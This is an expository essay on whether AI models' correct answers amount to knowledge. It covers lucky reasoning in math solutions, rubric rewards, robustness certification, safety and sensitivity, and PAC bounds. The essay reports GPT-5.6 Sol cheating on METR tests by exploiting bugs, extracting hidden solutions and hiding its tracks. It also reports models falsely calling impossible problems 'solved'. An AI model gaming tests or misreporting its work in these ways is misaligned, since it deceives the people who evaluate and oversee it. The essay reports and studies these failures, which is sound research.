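| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, and gets 1/4 | 22 |
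| Miracle Steps | Solves a wrong equation to get *x* = −827, then writes the correct *x* = 73 on the next line | 21 |

Some of these correct answers are much luckier than others. In one problem, a point goes through the same process six times. Each round reflects the point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the *y*-axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model had to undo six rounds of three steps each, but it counted each step as a round and so undid only two rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because two rounds always return a point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six. As with the stopped clock, a faulty method gave the right result because of a fact that played no part in the reasoning.

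Another version of the model, trained with a different reward, solved the same problem by proving that two rounds cancel out. It then made a slip in an unnecessary check, writing (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). This also counts as a false-positive solution, although the answer came from a valid proof, not luck. Failing to check that *x* is not zero is an intermediate case, since a competent mathematician might skip the check when the answer is obviously not zero.

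A count of false-positive solutions is a count of flawed arguments, only some of which are Gettier-like errors. When Mang and colleagues compared human and automatic checking, people judged the reasoning invalid in 152 of 403 correct answers (38 per cent) from the model rewarded only for its answers.

### Did the model remember the answers?

The right answer in a Miracle Step doesn't come from the steps before it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model had seen some of the problems and answers during its original training. To investigate, they made it give a final answer with no reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83 per cent for problems with Miracle Steps and 63 per cent for those with the other types of false-positive solution.

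Random guessing can't explain these rates. Answers in the AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6 per cent of the time. The problems weren't all easy either, because the model usually failed the harder ones even when it could reason at length.

But the model may have had partial information about the answer instead of a memory of it. For one problem whose answer is 809, its candidates included 807, 808 and 810, which look more like estimates than a remembered number. A model could also include the answer among 64 candidates without being able to recall it. And some answers may be easy to estimate from the question, which could produce both Miracle Steps and a high success rate in the test.

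Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for memorization is only a correlation. It shows that the model often had some access to the answer without written reasoning, and more often where Miracle Steps occurred, but it doesn't show that the model had memorized any particular answer. A more direct test would compare these problems with similar ones written after the model's training ended.

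### Stronger models on 32 selected problems

A model as small as Qwen3-4B might be unusually prone to such errors, so Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025. They chose 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. Each of the leading models wrote one solution to each problem, and people checked the reasoning:

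| Model | Correct answers | With invalid reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers picked problems on which a right answer is easy to reach by invalid means, so these figures do not estimate how often the models reason badly in general. The ranking is also rough, because it rests on one solution per problem. o4-mini tended to leave out steps, which made its reasoning hard to judge and may have inflated its count.

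One of the problems asks how many pairs of positive numbers *a* and *b* satisfy

> (1 + 2*a*)(2 + 2*b*)(2*a* + *b*) = 32*ab*

A valid solution can use the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are equal. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32*ab*, and equals it only when *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1, so there is exactly one pair. Claude 4 Sonnet found that pair by trial, tried some others without success, and declared that there were no more. GPT-5 also reached the right answer, but ignored a case in which it would have been dividing by zero.

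Claude's answer was at risk because a few trials would probably have missed a second solution with awkward values, if the equation had had one. GPT-5's answer may not have been at risk, since its omission mattered only if the denominator could be zero for some positive *a* and *b*.

### Rewarding the reasoning

If rewarding only the answer encourages these errors, one fix is to reward the reasoning too. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a 10-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem and use it to mark sample solutions. They then trained a small reward model to give similar marks, and repeated the original reinforcement learning with a mark for the whole solution instead of a point for the final answer.

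They tested both versions on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A model passes a problem under *verified pass@1024* if at least one of 1,024 attempts has the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. The score rose from 26.7 per cent with the answer reward to 62.6 per cent with the rubric reward. If only the final answer had to be right, the scores were 57.9 and 83.9 per cent. The types of flaw also changed:

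| Type of flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle Steps fell by 71 per cent, but errors that don't affect the answer became more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. In the problem about the point that goes through six rounds, for example, only the model with the rubric reward found the valid proof, but it then made a mistake in its final check.

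The improvement may be smaller than it looks in the table. The counts leave out flawed solutions that got full marks from Gemini, and a model trained to score well on rubrics might produce more of those. Even among solutions that got full marks from the small reward model, 17.6 per cent were flawed. When people checked the reasoning behind correct answers, they rejected 38 per cent of it for the model with the answer reward and 33 per cent for the model with the rubric reward, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

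Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks for training and judged the final results. In the comparison with human checkers, it caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people judged invalid, but it also rejected 93 of the 555 they judged sound. Even a few accepted invalid solutions matter, because a model needs only one accepted attempt in 1,024 to pass. If Gemini accepts 3 per cent of invalid solutions and its mistakes are independent, a model that reaches the right answer invalidly 50 times has about a 78 per cent chance of passing. However, eight of the nine invalid solutions that Gemini accepted came from the model with the answer reward, so these mistakes probably don't explain the other model's higher score. A proof-checking program could replace Gemini as the judge for problems that someone can state formally.

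### Correct actions with wrong explanations

Mathematics problems have known answers, but a model can also be right about what to do and wrong about why it works. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.5. One task was to make ten small programs run faster by changing how a compiler translates them into machine instructions. In each round:

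1. The model reads measurements of the running program, such as how often the processor looks for data in its fast memory, or cache, and doesn't find it there.
2. It states what is slowing the program down.
3. It chooses one of 12 changes, such as vectorization, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once.
4. It sees the new measurements and starts again.

An action counted as successful if it improved performance. An explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as the model had predicted. The other task was to tune a small image classifier by choosing among 24 changes to its training settings, with direct measurements of how well training was going.

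| Task | Successful actions | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning the classifier | 60% | 90% |

If both percentages cover the same rounds, the model improved a program while giving a wrong explanation in between 31 per cent (72 − 41) and 59 per cent (100 − 41) of rounds. For example, it proposed vectorization to reduce cache misses in the program jacobi-2d. The program got faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so something else must have caused the improvement. The best speed-up was only 1.27 per cent.

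Chacón Sartori compares these successes to Gettier cases. The comparison holds if the model used its false claim about the cache to infer that vectorization would help, as Smith used a false claim about Jones to infer his conclusion. But programmers have written about these techniques for decades, and the model may have learned that vectorization usually speeds up this kind of program. Its choice would then be fairly reliable, and the false explanation would not have affected it. The experiment can't show which happened, because what a model writes may not show what led to its choice.

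The measurements can also mislead, because a correct explanation may not show up in any available measurement, and a measurement can change as predicted for an unrelated reason. Chacón Sartori estimates the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. In a further experiment that varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, the average share of successful actions never exceeded about 33 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in the main result, so the share seems to depend heavily on the setup.

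The classifier task shows the opposite mismatch. In at least 30 per cent of rounds, a correct explanation accompanied an unsuccessful action. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, found a similar mismatch when they gave three recent models physically impossible engineering problems. The models failed to reject the problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of these, according to AI raters and numerical checks, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still reported the original as "solved".

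### Recall and cheating

A remembered answer can be reliable without any derivation: someone can remember that Elizabeth I died in 1603 without working it out. If a model has seen a competition problem and its answer many times, a Miracle Step may come from dependable memory rather than luck. The written solution is still useless as a proof, and anyone who applies its method to another problem may get a wrong answer.

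How reliably a model recalls a fact depends partly on how often the fact appeared in its training data. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model that has had only its initial training on text should have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If 20 per cent of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in its training text, and later training can change this. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear often. A model can state a capital and an obscure birthday in the same confident tone, although it is likely to recall only the capital reliably.

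Cheating differs from both luck and recall. Suppose an engineer rewards a controller whenever the thermometer reads at most 22 °C, and the controller learns to blow cold air at the thermometer instead of cooling the room. The low readings aren't accidental and may occur every time, but they aren't evidence that the room is cool.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes similar behavior in a model from 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks, and it cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model. The evaluation was by the nonprofit research group METR, which measures a model's *50% time horizon*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the estimated time that people would need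 for tasks the model completes successfully half the time. METR (2026) calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model and the same attempts. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, since it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

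## Testing whether the answer would still have been right

The language model that miscounted the rounds of reflections still found the right starting point, (−7, −1). If the problem had specified five rounds rather than six, the same mistake would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct (7, 3). Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 °C is right when the room is at 20 °C, but it would still show 20 °C if the room were at 30 °C. Both answers are correct, but a small change in the situation would have made them wrong. Two conditions on knowledge, sensitivity and safety, make this idea precise, and engineers can turn both into tests.

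### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that someone who knows a claim would not have believed it if it had been false. This is the sensitivity condition. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have all defended a rival condition, safety, on which a belief that amounts to knowledge could not easily have been false, though Sosa later gave it up. In terms of possible worlds:

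- A belief in φ is *sensitive* if the agent does not believe φ in the nearest worlds where φ is false.
- A belief in φ is *safe* if φ is true in nearly all the nearby worlds where the agent believes φ.

Let B φ now mean just that the agent believes φ, and read □→ as "if this were so, that would be so". Sensitivity is then ¬φ □→ ¬B φ, and safety is B φ □→ φ. The two formulas would be equivalent with an ordinary "if", but they differ here because we check them in different worlds. We check sensitivity in the nearest worlds where φ is false, however far they are from the actual one, whereas we check safety only in worlds near the actual one, and φ may be true in all of them.

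Let φ be the claim that the room is at most 22 °C or, for Henry, that he sees a barn:

| Case | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermometer | Yes | Yes, if it could not easily have been stuck |
| Stuck thermometer in an office that is often hot | No | No |
| Stuck thermometer in a cellar that is never hot | No | Yes |
| Henry, looking at a real barn among fakes | No | No |

If the cellar had been hot, the controller would not have detected it, but the cellar could not easily have been hot. The controller's belief is therefore safe, even though the thermometer reading is no evidence for it.

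Pritchard accepts that safety is not enough for knowledge, and illustrates this with a thermometer example of his own. Temp uses a broken thermometer whose readings vary at random, but someone hidden in the room keeps adjusting the heating to match them. Temp's beliefs about the temperature could not easily be false, but they still don't seem to be knowledge, because the temperature depends on the readings instead of the readings depending on the temperature.

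A belief can also be sensitive without being safe. The controller in the tenth room has a working thermometer, while the nine identical rooms are hot and have stuck ones. If the tenth room had been hot, its thermometer would have shown it. The controller's belief that its room is not hot is still unsafe, because the technician could easily have installed it in one of the other nine rooms, where it would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

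### The red barn

Sensitivity conflicts with closure, the principle that if an agent knows one thing and knows that a second follows from it, the agent also knows the second. Suppose the thermometer works and the room is at 20 °C. The controller's belief that the room is at most 22 °C is sensitive. This belief implies that the controller is not in a hot room with a thermometer stuck at 20 °C. But if it were in such a room, it would read 20 °C and still believe that it wasn't. So if knowledge requires sensitivity, the controller can know that the room is at most 22 °C but can't know that it isn't in a hot room with a stuck thermometer.

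The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the classic version, in which a person knows that she has hands but doesn't know that she isn't a handless brain in a vat. Nozick accepted this result and denied that closure always holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle*, closure also fails on Fred Dretske's account of knowledge.

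Losing closure for brains in vats may be tolerable. Saul Kripke found an example without any such exotic possibility. Suppose that nobody can paint the fake barns red, and that Henry is looking at a real red barn:

1. Henry believes that it is a red barn. If it had not been one, he would have seen something of another color and would not have believed this. The belief is sensitive.
2. Henry also believes that it is a barn. If it had not been one, it would have been a fake of another color, and he would have taken it for a barn. This belief is not sensitive.

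On Nozick's account, Henry then knows that he sees a red barn but doesn't know that he sees a barn. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, describes the general problem that someone can know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *q*. Nozick pointed this out himself, but many critics think it refutes his account. A tester who relied on sensitivity would have to approve the label "red barn" and reject the label "barn" for the same photograph.

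The simplest version of safety has the same trouble, since Henry could easily have mistaken a fake for a barn, but not for a red barn. Its defenders can reply that he believes there is a barn because he sees something that looks like a *red* barn, and that nearby beliefs formed on that basis are all true, so he knows both claims. The same reply works for sensitivity here, but not in the controller case, because a stuck thermometer in a hot room gives the same reading as a working one in a cool room.

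### Beliefs that could not have been false

Nozick had another reason to consider how a person forms a belief. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her that he was fine, and she would have believed them. Her belief is therefore not sensitive, although she clearly knows that he is well. To solve this, Nozick held the method fixed. If the boy had been ill, looking at him would not have led her to believe he was well. Pritchard's 2005 definition of safety, which *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) quotes, likewise covers only worlds in which the believer forms the belief in the same way.

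The definition of safety needs a further change to handle mathematics. Suppose a program labels every whole number "prime". It is right about 17, and since 17 could not have failed to be prime, this belief automatically counts as safe, as does every other belief in a necessary truth. Yet the same method would have given a wrong answer about 18. A better definition is that a belief is safe if the agent's method could not easily have led to a false belief, whether about this claim or a similar one.

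We can criticize the answer (−7, −1) in the same way, even though it is true in every world. The model treated each step as a whole round, and that method fails for five rounds. But someone could describe the method more narrowly as "undo six steps in this six-round problem", and then it never fails. For a neural network, a tester could take the method to be the whole network, and then a mistake about birds might count against a medical diagnosis. At the other extreme, the tester could take it to be the exact calculation on one exact input, which always gives the same answer. A useful description lies somewhere between these, but the definition of safety does not specify where.

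### Three ways to change the case

Consider again the building where the lights usually went with the heat. The thermometer was right in 90 per cent of hours there, and the lights in 95 per cent. A tester starts with a cool room, the lights off and a controller that says "cool". There are three things to try:

- Change the target and hold the background fixed: heat the room, but leave the lights off. The controller should now say "hot". This is a test of sensitivity.
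- Hold the target fixed and change the background: leave the room cool, but switch on the lights. The controller should still say "cool". This corresponds to another of Nozick's conditions, that someone who knows a claim would also have believed it in slightly different circumstances where it was true.
- Sample from likely conditions of use: record many hours in the building where the controller will work, keep those in which it says "cool", and count how often it is right. This is a rough test of safety.

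If cool and hot hours are equally common, three controllers would have these shares of correct answers:

| Controller | Room heated, lights off | Room cool, lights on | "Cool" verdicts in the training building | "Cool" verdicts where lights are unrelated to heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the thermometer | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows the lights | 0% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Stuck on "cool" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

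The controller that follows the lights fails both experiments but does best on a sample from the training building. The stuck controller would pass any test that changes only the background, because its answer never changes.

With images, a tester has to edit the picture. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that identifies a gull on water. The tester replaces the gull with a warbler and keeps the water. If the model still answers "gull", it was probably relying on the background. DeGrave and his colleagues changed the background when they swapped the letters between X-rays. Such an edit can leave a visible seam, and the network may react to that instead of the intended change, so their control with random patches was important.

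### When a model can give its users knowledge

Vandenburgh argues that users should trust a model only if its answers are safe. His argument has three premises:

1. To trust a model is to accept its answers without further inquiry.
2. Accepting an answer in this way is appropriate only for someone in a position to know that it is correct.
3. A belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.

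Someone who thinks reliability is enough can reject the second premise. If a diagnosis is 99 per cent likely to be right and another test would be slow and painful, a hospital may reasonably begin treatment without claiming to know. Vandenburgh's premise is more plausible when further inquiry is easy or when a mistake would harm someone who never agreed to the risk.

He also resists stricter demands on models, such as the demand that a model ignore every irrelevant input. His program that computes *x* + 0.3*xy* uses the irrelevant *y*, and an explanation tool would correctly report this, yet the program's answers are always right. Evidence that a model uses an irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to test it further, but it doesn't prove that the model's answers are unsafe.

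Another demand is that no small change to an input ever fool the model. Researchers have changed a network's answer by altering a single pixel, but people are also easy to fool. Dretske imagines a zoo that paints mules to look like zebras. Visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are looking at zebras, because nobody there is likely to have painted a mule. Vandenburgh concludes that a model needs to withstand attacks only where attacks are likely. For a hospital, restricting access to its X-ray system might work just as well as making the model robust. On social media, where anyone can upload an altered image, the model itself may have to be robust.

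Vandenburgh shows that comparing the pixels of two images does not reliably measure how near two worlds are. If a patient had stood a few centimeters to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel might have changed. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of an ill patient's, the two images would be identical even though the patients' situations were very different.

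He suggests using probability instead. On this view, a possibility is near if it is likely enough, given the model's answer. Take his detector that mistakes SARS for Covid-19. Suppose that it labels every patient with either disease "Covid" and makes no other errors, and that a possibility is near if its probability is above 5 per cent:

| SARS patients per 100 Covid patients | Share of "Covid" verdicts that are wrong | Is SARS a near possibility? |
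|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/101 = 1.0% | No |
| 5 | 5/105 = 4.8% | No |
| 6 | 6/106 = 5.7% | Yes |
| 50 | 50/150 = 33.3% | Yes |

With 50 SARS patients, even the 100 correct diagnoses are unsafe, which agrees with the usual verdict on Henry. But admitting the sixth SARS patient is enough to make all 100 unsafe, and it is hard to believe that one admission could do that.

The proposal also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In the Blue Bus case, the company runs 80 per cent of the buses. If one rival runs the other 20 per cent, its involvement is a near possibility, and blaming Blue Bus is unsafe. If 20 rivals run 1 per cent each, no single rival passes the 5 per cent threshold, and the same verdict is safe. We could avoid this by grouping all the rivals together, but then safety is just a threshold on the share of correct verdicts under local conditions. A lottery ticket owner's belief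 that her ticket will lose would pass that test, although many people deny that she knows it will.

### Robustness as a modal formula

If engineers are to test a system for robustness, they need to state exactly what they require. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, does this with *statistical epistemic logic*. Its possible worlds are datasets. Each row of a dataset contains an input, its correct label and the classifier's label. Three pieces of notation are enough for a typical requirement:

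- P[0.99, 1] ψ is true if a row drawn at random satisfies ψ with a probability of at least 0.99.
- ψ ⊃ χ is true if χ holds for the part of the dataset whose rows satisfy ψ.
- K^ε χ is true if χ holds for every dataset that someone could make by changing each input by at most ε.

Kawamoto applies them to a well-known attack in which a little noise made a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. A requirement that rules this out, with a 1 per cent allowance for error, is:

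> K^ε (panda ⊃ P[0.99, 1] ¬gibbon)

Here "panda" means that a person would recognize the image as a panda, and "gibbon" means that the classifier labels it a gibbon. The formula means that however someone alters the test images, as long as no image changes by more than ε, the classifier labels as gibbons at most 1 per cent of those that people still recognize as pandas. Because "panda" is inside the brackets, this limit applies only to images that people recognize as pandas after the change. Kawamoto first considers a formula with "panda" outside the brackets, which would rule out the label "gibbon" even for altered images that nobody could still recognize as pandas.

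The same notation distinguishes two requirements for a self-driving car. "Recall robustness" protects pedestrians by requiring the car to detect a pedestrian in, say, 90 per cent of the altered images in which people see one. "Precision robustness" guards against needless sudden braking by requiring that people see a pedestrian in 90 per cent of the altered images in which the car detects one. Precision robustness is closer to safety in the epistemological sense, because both concern whether a positive verdict is true in nearby cases. Nozick's sensitivity is more like what doctors call specificity, the share of healthy people a test clears. Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean recall.

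K^ε obeys the truth principle, since the original dataset is one of those it covers. But it lacks positive introspection, because two changes of size ε can add up to a change of 2ε. A classifier can therefore meet a requirement at every dataset within ε of the original, yet fail it at one reached by a second change of size ε. Williamson's margin-for-error model has the same structure.

Kawamoto provides a language for stating requirements but no way to check them. There are far too many altered datasets to try them all, and no formula can define which images people would recognize as pandas.

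### What a certified radius guarantees

For a single input, a proof can sometimes replace endless trials. A *certified robustness radius* is a distance within which a classifier provably gives the same answer. One way to find it is to use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. Suppose "Covid" scores 0.9 and "healthy" scores 0.1, and neither can change by more than 2 per unit of distance. The gap of 0.8 can shrink by at most 4 per unit, so the answer cannot change within a distance of 0.2 of the input. Another technique, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer.

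The proof covers every input within the radius, including attacks that nobody has thought of. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, while safety requires the answer to be true. A detector that labels every X-ray "Covid" has an infinite radius. The radius also depends on a distance between inputs, so it has the problem Vandenburgh found with pixels and can exclude the case where the patient stands slightly to one side. Nor can the proof rule out that the patient has SARS, however near that possibility is.

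A small change to an input can change the right answer. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare "I am happy" with "I am sad". The correct label changes if the task is to identify the mood, but not if it is to identify the sentence structure, so no single measure of distance between sentences suits both tasks. The transformer, the design behind most language models, also has no Lipschitz bound in its standard form, meaning there is no fixed limit on how much its output can change relative to a change in its input.

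Sun and colleagues propose measuring distance inside the network instead, and tracking changes in its error rather than its answer, so that errors count even when the answer stays the same. However, their guarantee is probabilistic and gives little weight to unusual inputs, which may be the ones an attacker chooses.

### What an agent must learn to cope with every change

All these tests treat the system as a black box. If it did well under enough different changes, we could also conclude something about what it had learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which specifies what affects what and how strongly. They measure success by *regret*, the difference between the agent's average score and the best possible one. The theorem has four main assumptions:

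- The agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not affect the parts of the environment its score depends on.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent has low regret after every *local intervention* on the environment, and after every random mixture of them. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or changes it in a way that depends only on its own value, such as adding 5 degrees.
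- Someone tells the agent which intervention has taken place.

Decisions can reveal a causal model. For example, an agent without a thermometer has to say whether a room is cool or hot. The room is hot in 20 per cent of hours. An experimenter announces that she will heat the room with probability *q* and otherwise leave it alone. The room is then hot with probability *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which reaches one half when *q* is 0.375. The agent does best to switch from "cool" to "hot" at that point, so anyone who sees it switch there can work out the original 20 per cent.

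The experimenter then repeats this after telling the agent that she turned on the lights herself. If the agent still switches at 0.375, its decisions imply that the lights do not heat the room. An agent that had learned only that lit rooms are usually hot would say "hot" even when *q* is 0, and would be wrong 80 per cent of the time. Richens and Everitt recover the whole model from switching points like these.

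If the agent is optimal, the recovered model is exact. If the agent has a small regret, the model's errors grow in proportion to that regret, and weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except finely tuned ones, such as an environment where a variable affects how widely the score varies but never its average.

The theorem implies that an observer could extract a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent need not contain anything that looks like one. Nobody can test every mixture of interventions, so good results on a finite set of tests do not establish that the agent has the full model. The theorem is more useful for showing what training cannot achieve. If the data do not settle whether lights heat rooms or people turn on lights in hot rooms, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every intervention on the lights.

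Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a controller that turns on the cooling. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a parallel result for agents that can pursue many new goals in one environment. Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception because they can act optimally without learning how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

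In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires low regret only on average and allows the agent to act at random. The proof uses the agent's bets to estimate the probabilities it acts on. Suppose the agent has to open a window in a hot room ten times, and first bet on whether the room will cool more than *k* times or at most *k* times. If it bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and on "at most *k*" otherwise, its implied probability that opening the window cools the room is about (3 − 0.5)/10, or 25 per cent. More attempts give a more precise estimate.

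Nayebi also proved that such bets do not generally show what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose the room is cool in half of all hours with the window open, and in half with it shut. In one possible environment, the same hours are cool either way. In another, opening the window would warm every cool room and cool every hot one. All the bets would come out the same in both, but only in the first would a room that is now cool with the window shut have stayed cool with it open. In an environment that involves chance, a tester can therefore know how often a system is right after every intervention without knowing whether a particular answer would still have been right.

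In practice, the agent may have to work out from experience what has changed. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied such agents in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Suppose a controller reads 20 °C in two buildings, but in one of them all the thermometers read 5 degrees too low. It needs to act differently in each, so its memory must contain something that distinguishes the buildings. Yamin and colleagues calculated how different its memory must be. Suppose the agent always reaches this situation, a wrong action loses at least 1 point, and its total score is within 0.1 points of the best possible in both buildings. If later points count almost as much as earlier ones, the distributions of its memory states in the two buildings must differ by at least about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

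### Which worlds are near

Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Safety has a similar limit, because it rules out errors only in nearby worlds, and philosophers have no agreed rule for which worlds those are. Williamson does not try to give an independent rule. *Knowledge Under Threat* explains that his notion of a "similar" case depends on our grasp of what knowledge is. That may be acceptable in a theory that takes knowledge as basic, but it doesn't help an engineer choose which X-rays to include in a test.

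Vandenburgh uses two standards for which cases count as near, and they can conflict. When he replaces the gull with a warbler, the new case counts as near because only the bird has changed. When he discusses SARS, a case counts as near because it is likely. Warblers rarely sit on open water, so a model that recognizes gulls by the water is unsafe if near means similar, but may be safe if near means likely. A birdwatcher at the coast might prefer the likelihood standard, but someone using the model at a zoo, where any bird can be next to any pond, would have to test it with different birds against the same background.

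Testers can estimate likelihood from records, but those records come from before the system was in use. People may change their behavior once they know how the system works. If a bank's program favors applicants who mention a particular kind of job, more applicants will mention one. An error that was too rare to count as near during the test can then become common, so the program's approvals are no longer safe even though the program hasn't changed.

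## Statistical guarantees for a method and for a single answer

A tester who can't say which possible worlds are near can still count how often a method is right over a stated population of cases. Statistical theory turns such counts into guarantees with exact error rates. Most of these guarantees apply to a method over many cases, but a patient or a building manager usually wants to know whether a single answer is right. Some learning algorithms guarantee individual answers, but they often have to decline to answer.

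### Justification from a good record

In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) notes that he left the required share of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above half. Justification depends on the process that actually produced the belief. If Arthur justifiably believes two things that together imply a third, but believes the third only because he hopes it is true, his third belief is unjustified. He had good premises available, but he formed the belief by wishful thinking, which is unreliable.

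This view, called reliabilism, suits computers, because nobody can check every step of a large computation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that researchers can still be justified in believing the results of a simulation if it reliably produces true ones. They call this computational reliabilism. Goldman didn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek do ask for reasons, which can come from four sources:

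- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between models built in different ways;
- a history of earlier successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which is rather weak evidence by itself.

These sources must be reliable too. A simulation that needs random starting positions isn't trustworthy if its random-number generator produces patterns. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

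Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and warns against relying on test scores alone. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photos, to distinguish convicted or wanted people from people without convictions. It had an AUC of 0.95. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This control shows that the real labels were correlated with something in the photos, though not necessarily with the faces.

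Durán denies that the score justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Goldman's simple principle seems to imply that the belief is justified if the network really is right that often. Durán can reply that reliability is a propensity to perform well over an appropriate range of cases, so a test score is only evidence of it. He doubts that the score would hold up on larger and more varied data. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly holds that a reliable process gives people reasons to use its outputs, and that further evidence can override those reasons.

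A track record can't show that an instrument is reliable if the record comes from that same instrument. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is reliable. Similarly, a controller that checked its conclusions against its own thermometer would score 100 per cent whether the thermometer was working or stuck.

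### What a sample can establish

The standard theory of how far a record supports predictions is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In its simplest form, a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, H, one of which is always right. It sees *n* labeled examples and picks any rule that fits them all. The examples and the future cases come at random from the same distribution. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 24* (2025) gives the number of examples it needs:

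> *n* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm. With this many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the chosen rule is wrong on at most a share ε of future cases. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" to δ, which allows for an unrepresentative sample. The proof is short:

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases.
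2. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and fits all *n* with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits every example is at most |H|e^(−ε*n*).
4. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *n* gives the formula.

UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1* applies the sample-size bound to cases described by ten yes-or-no features. A rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. 312 examples are enough to give a 99 per cent probability that the learned rule's error is at most 5 per cent. With 100 features, 2,290 examples are enough, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

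If no candidate rule is always right, the formula becomes *n* ≥ (1/2ε²)(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)). A sample of this size guarantees that every rule's error on the sample is within ε of its true error. For ten features, this takes 3,257 examples. The formula also applies to testing one finished classifier, where |H| is 1. A tester then needs 1,060 new cases to be 99 per cent sure of estimating the error to within 5 percentage points.

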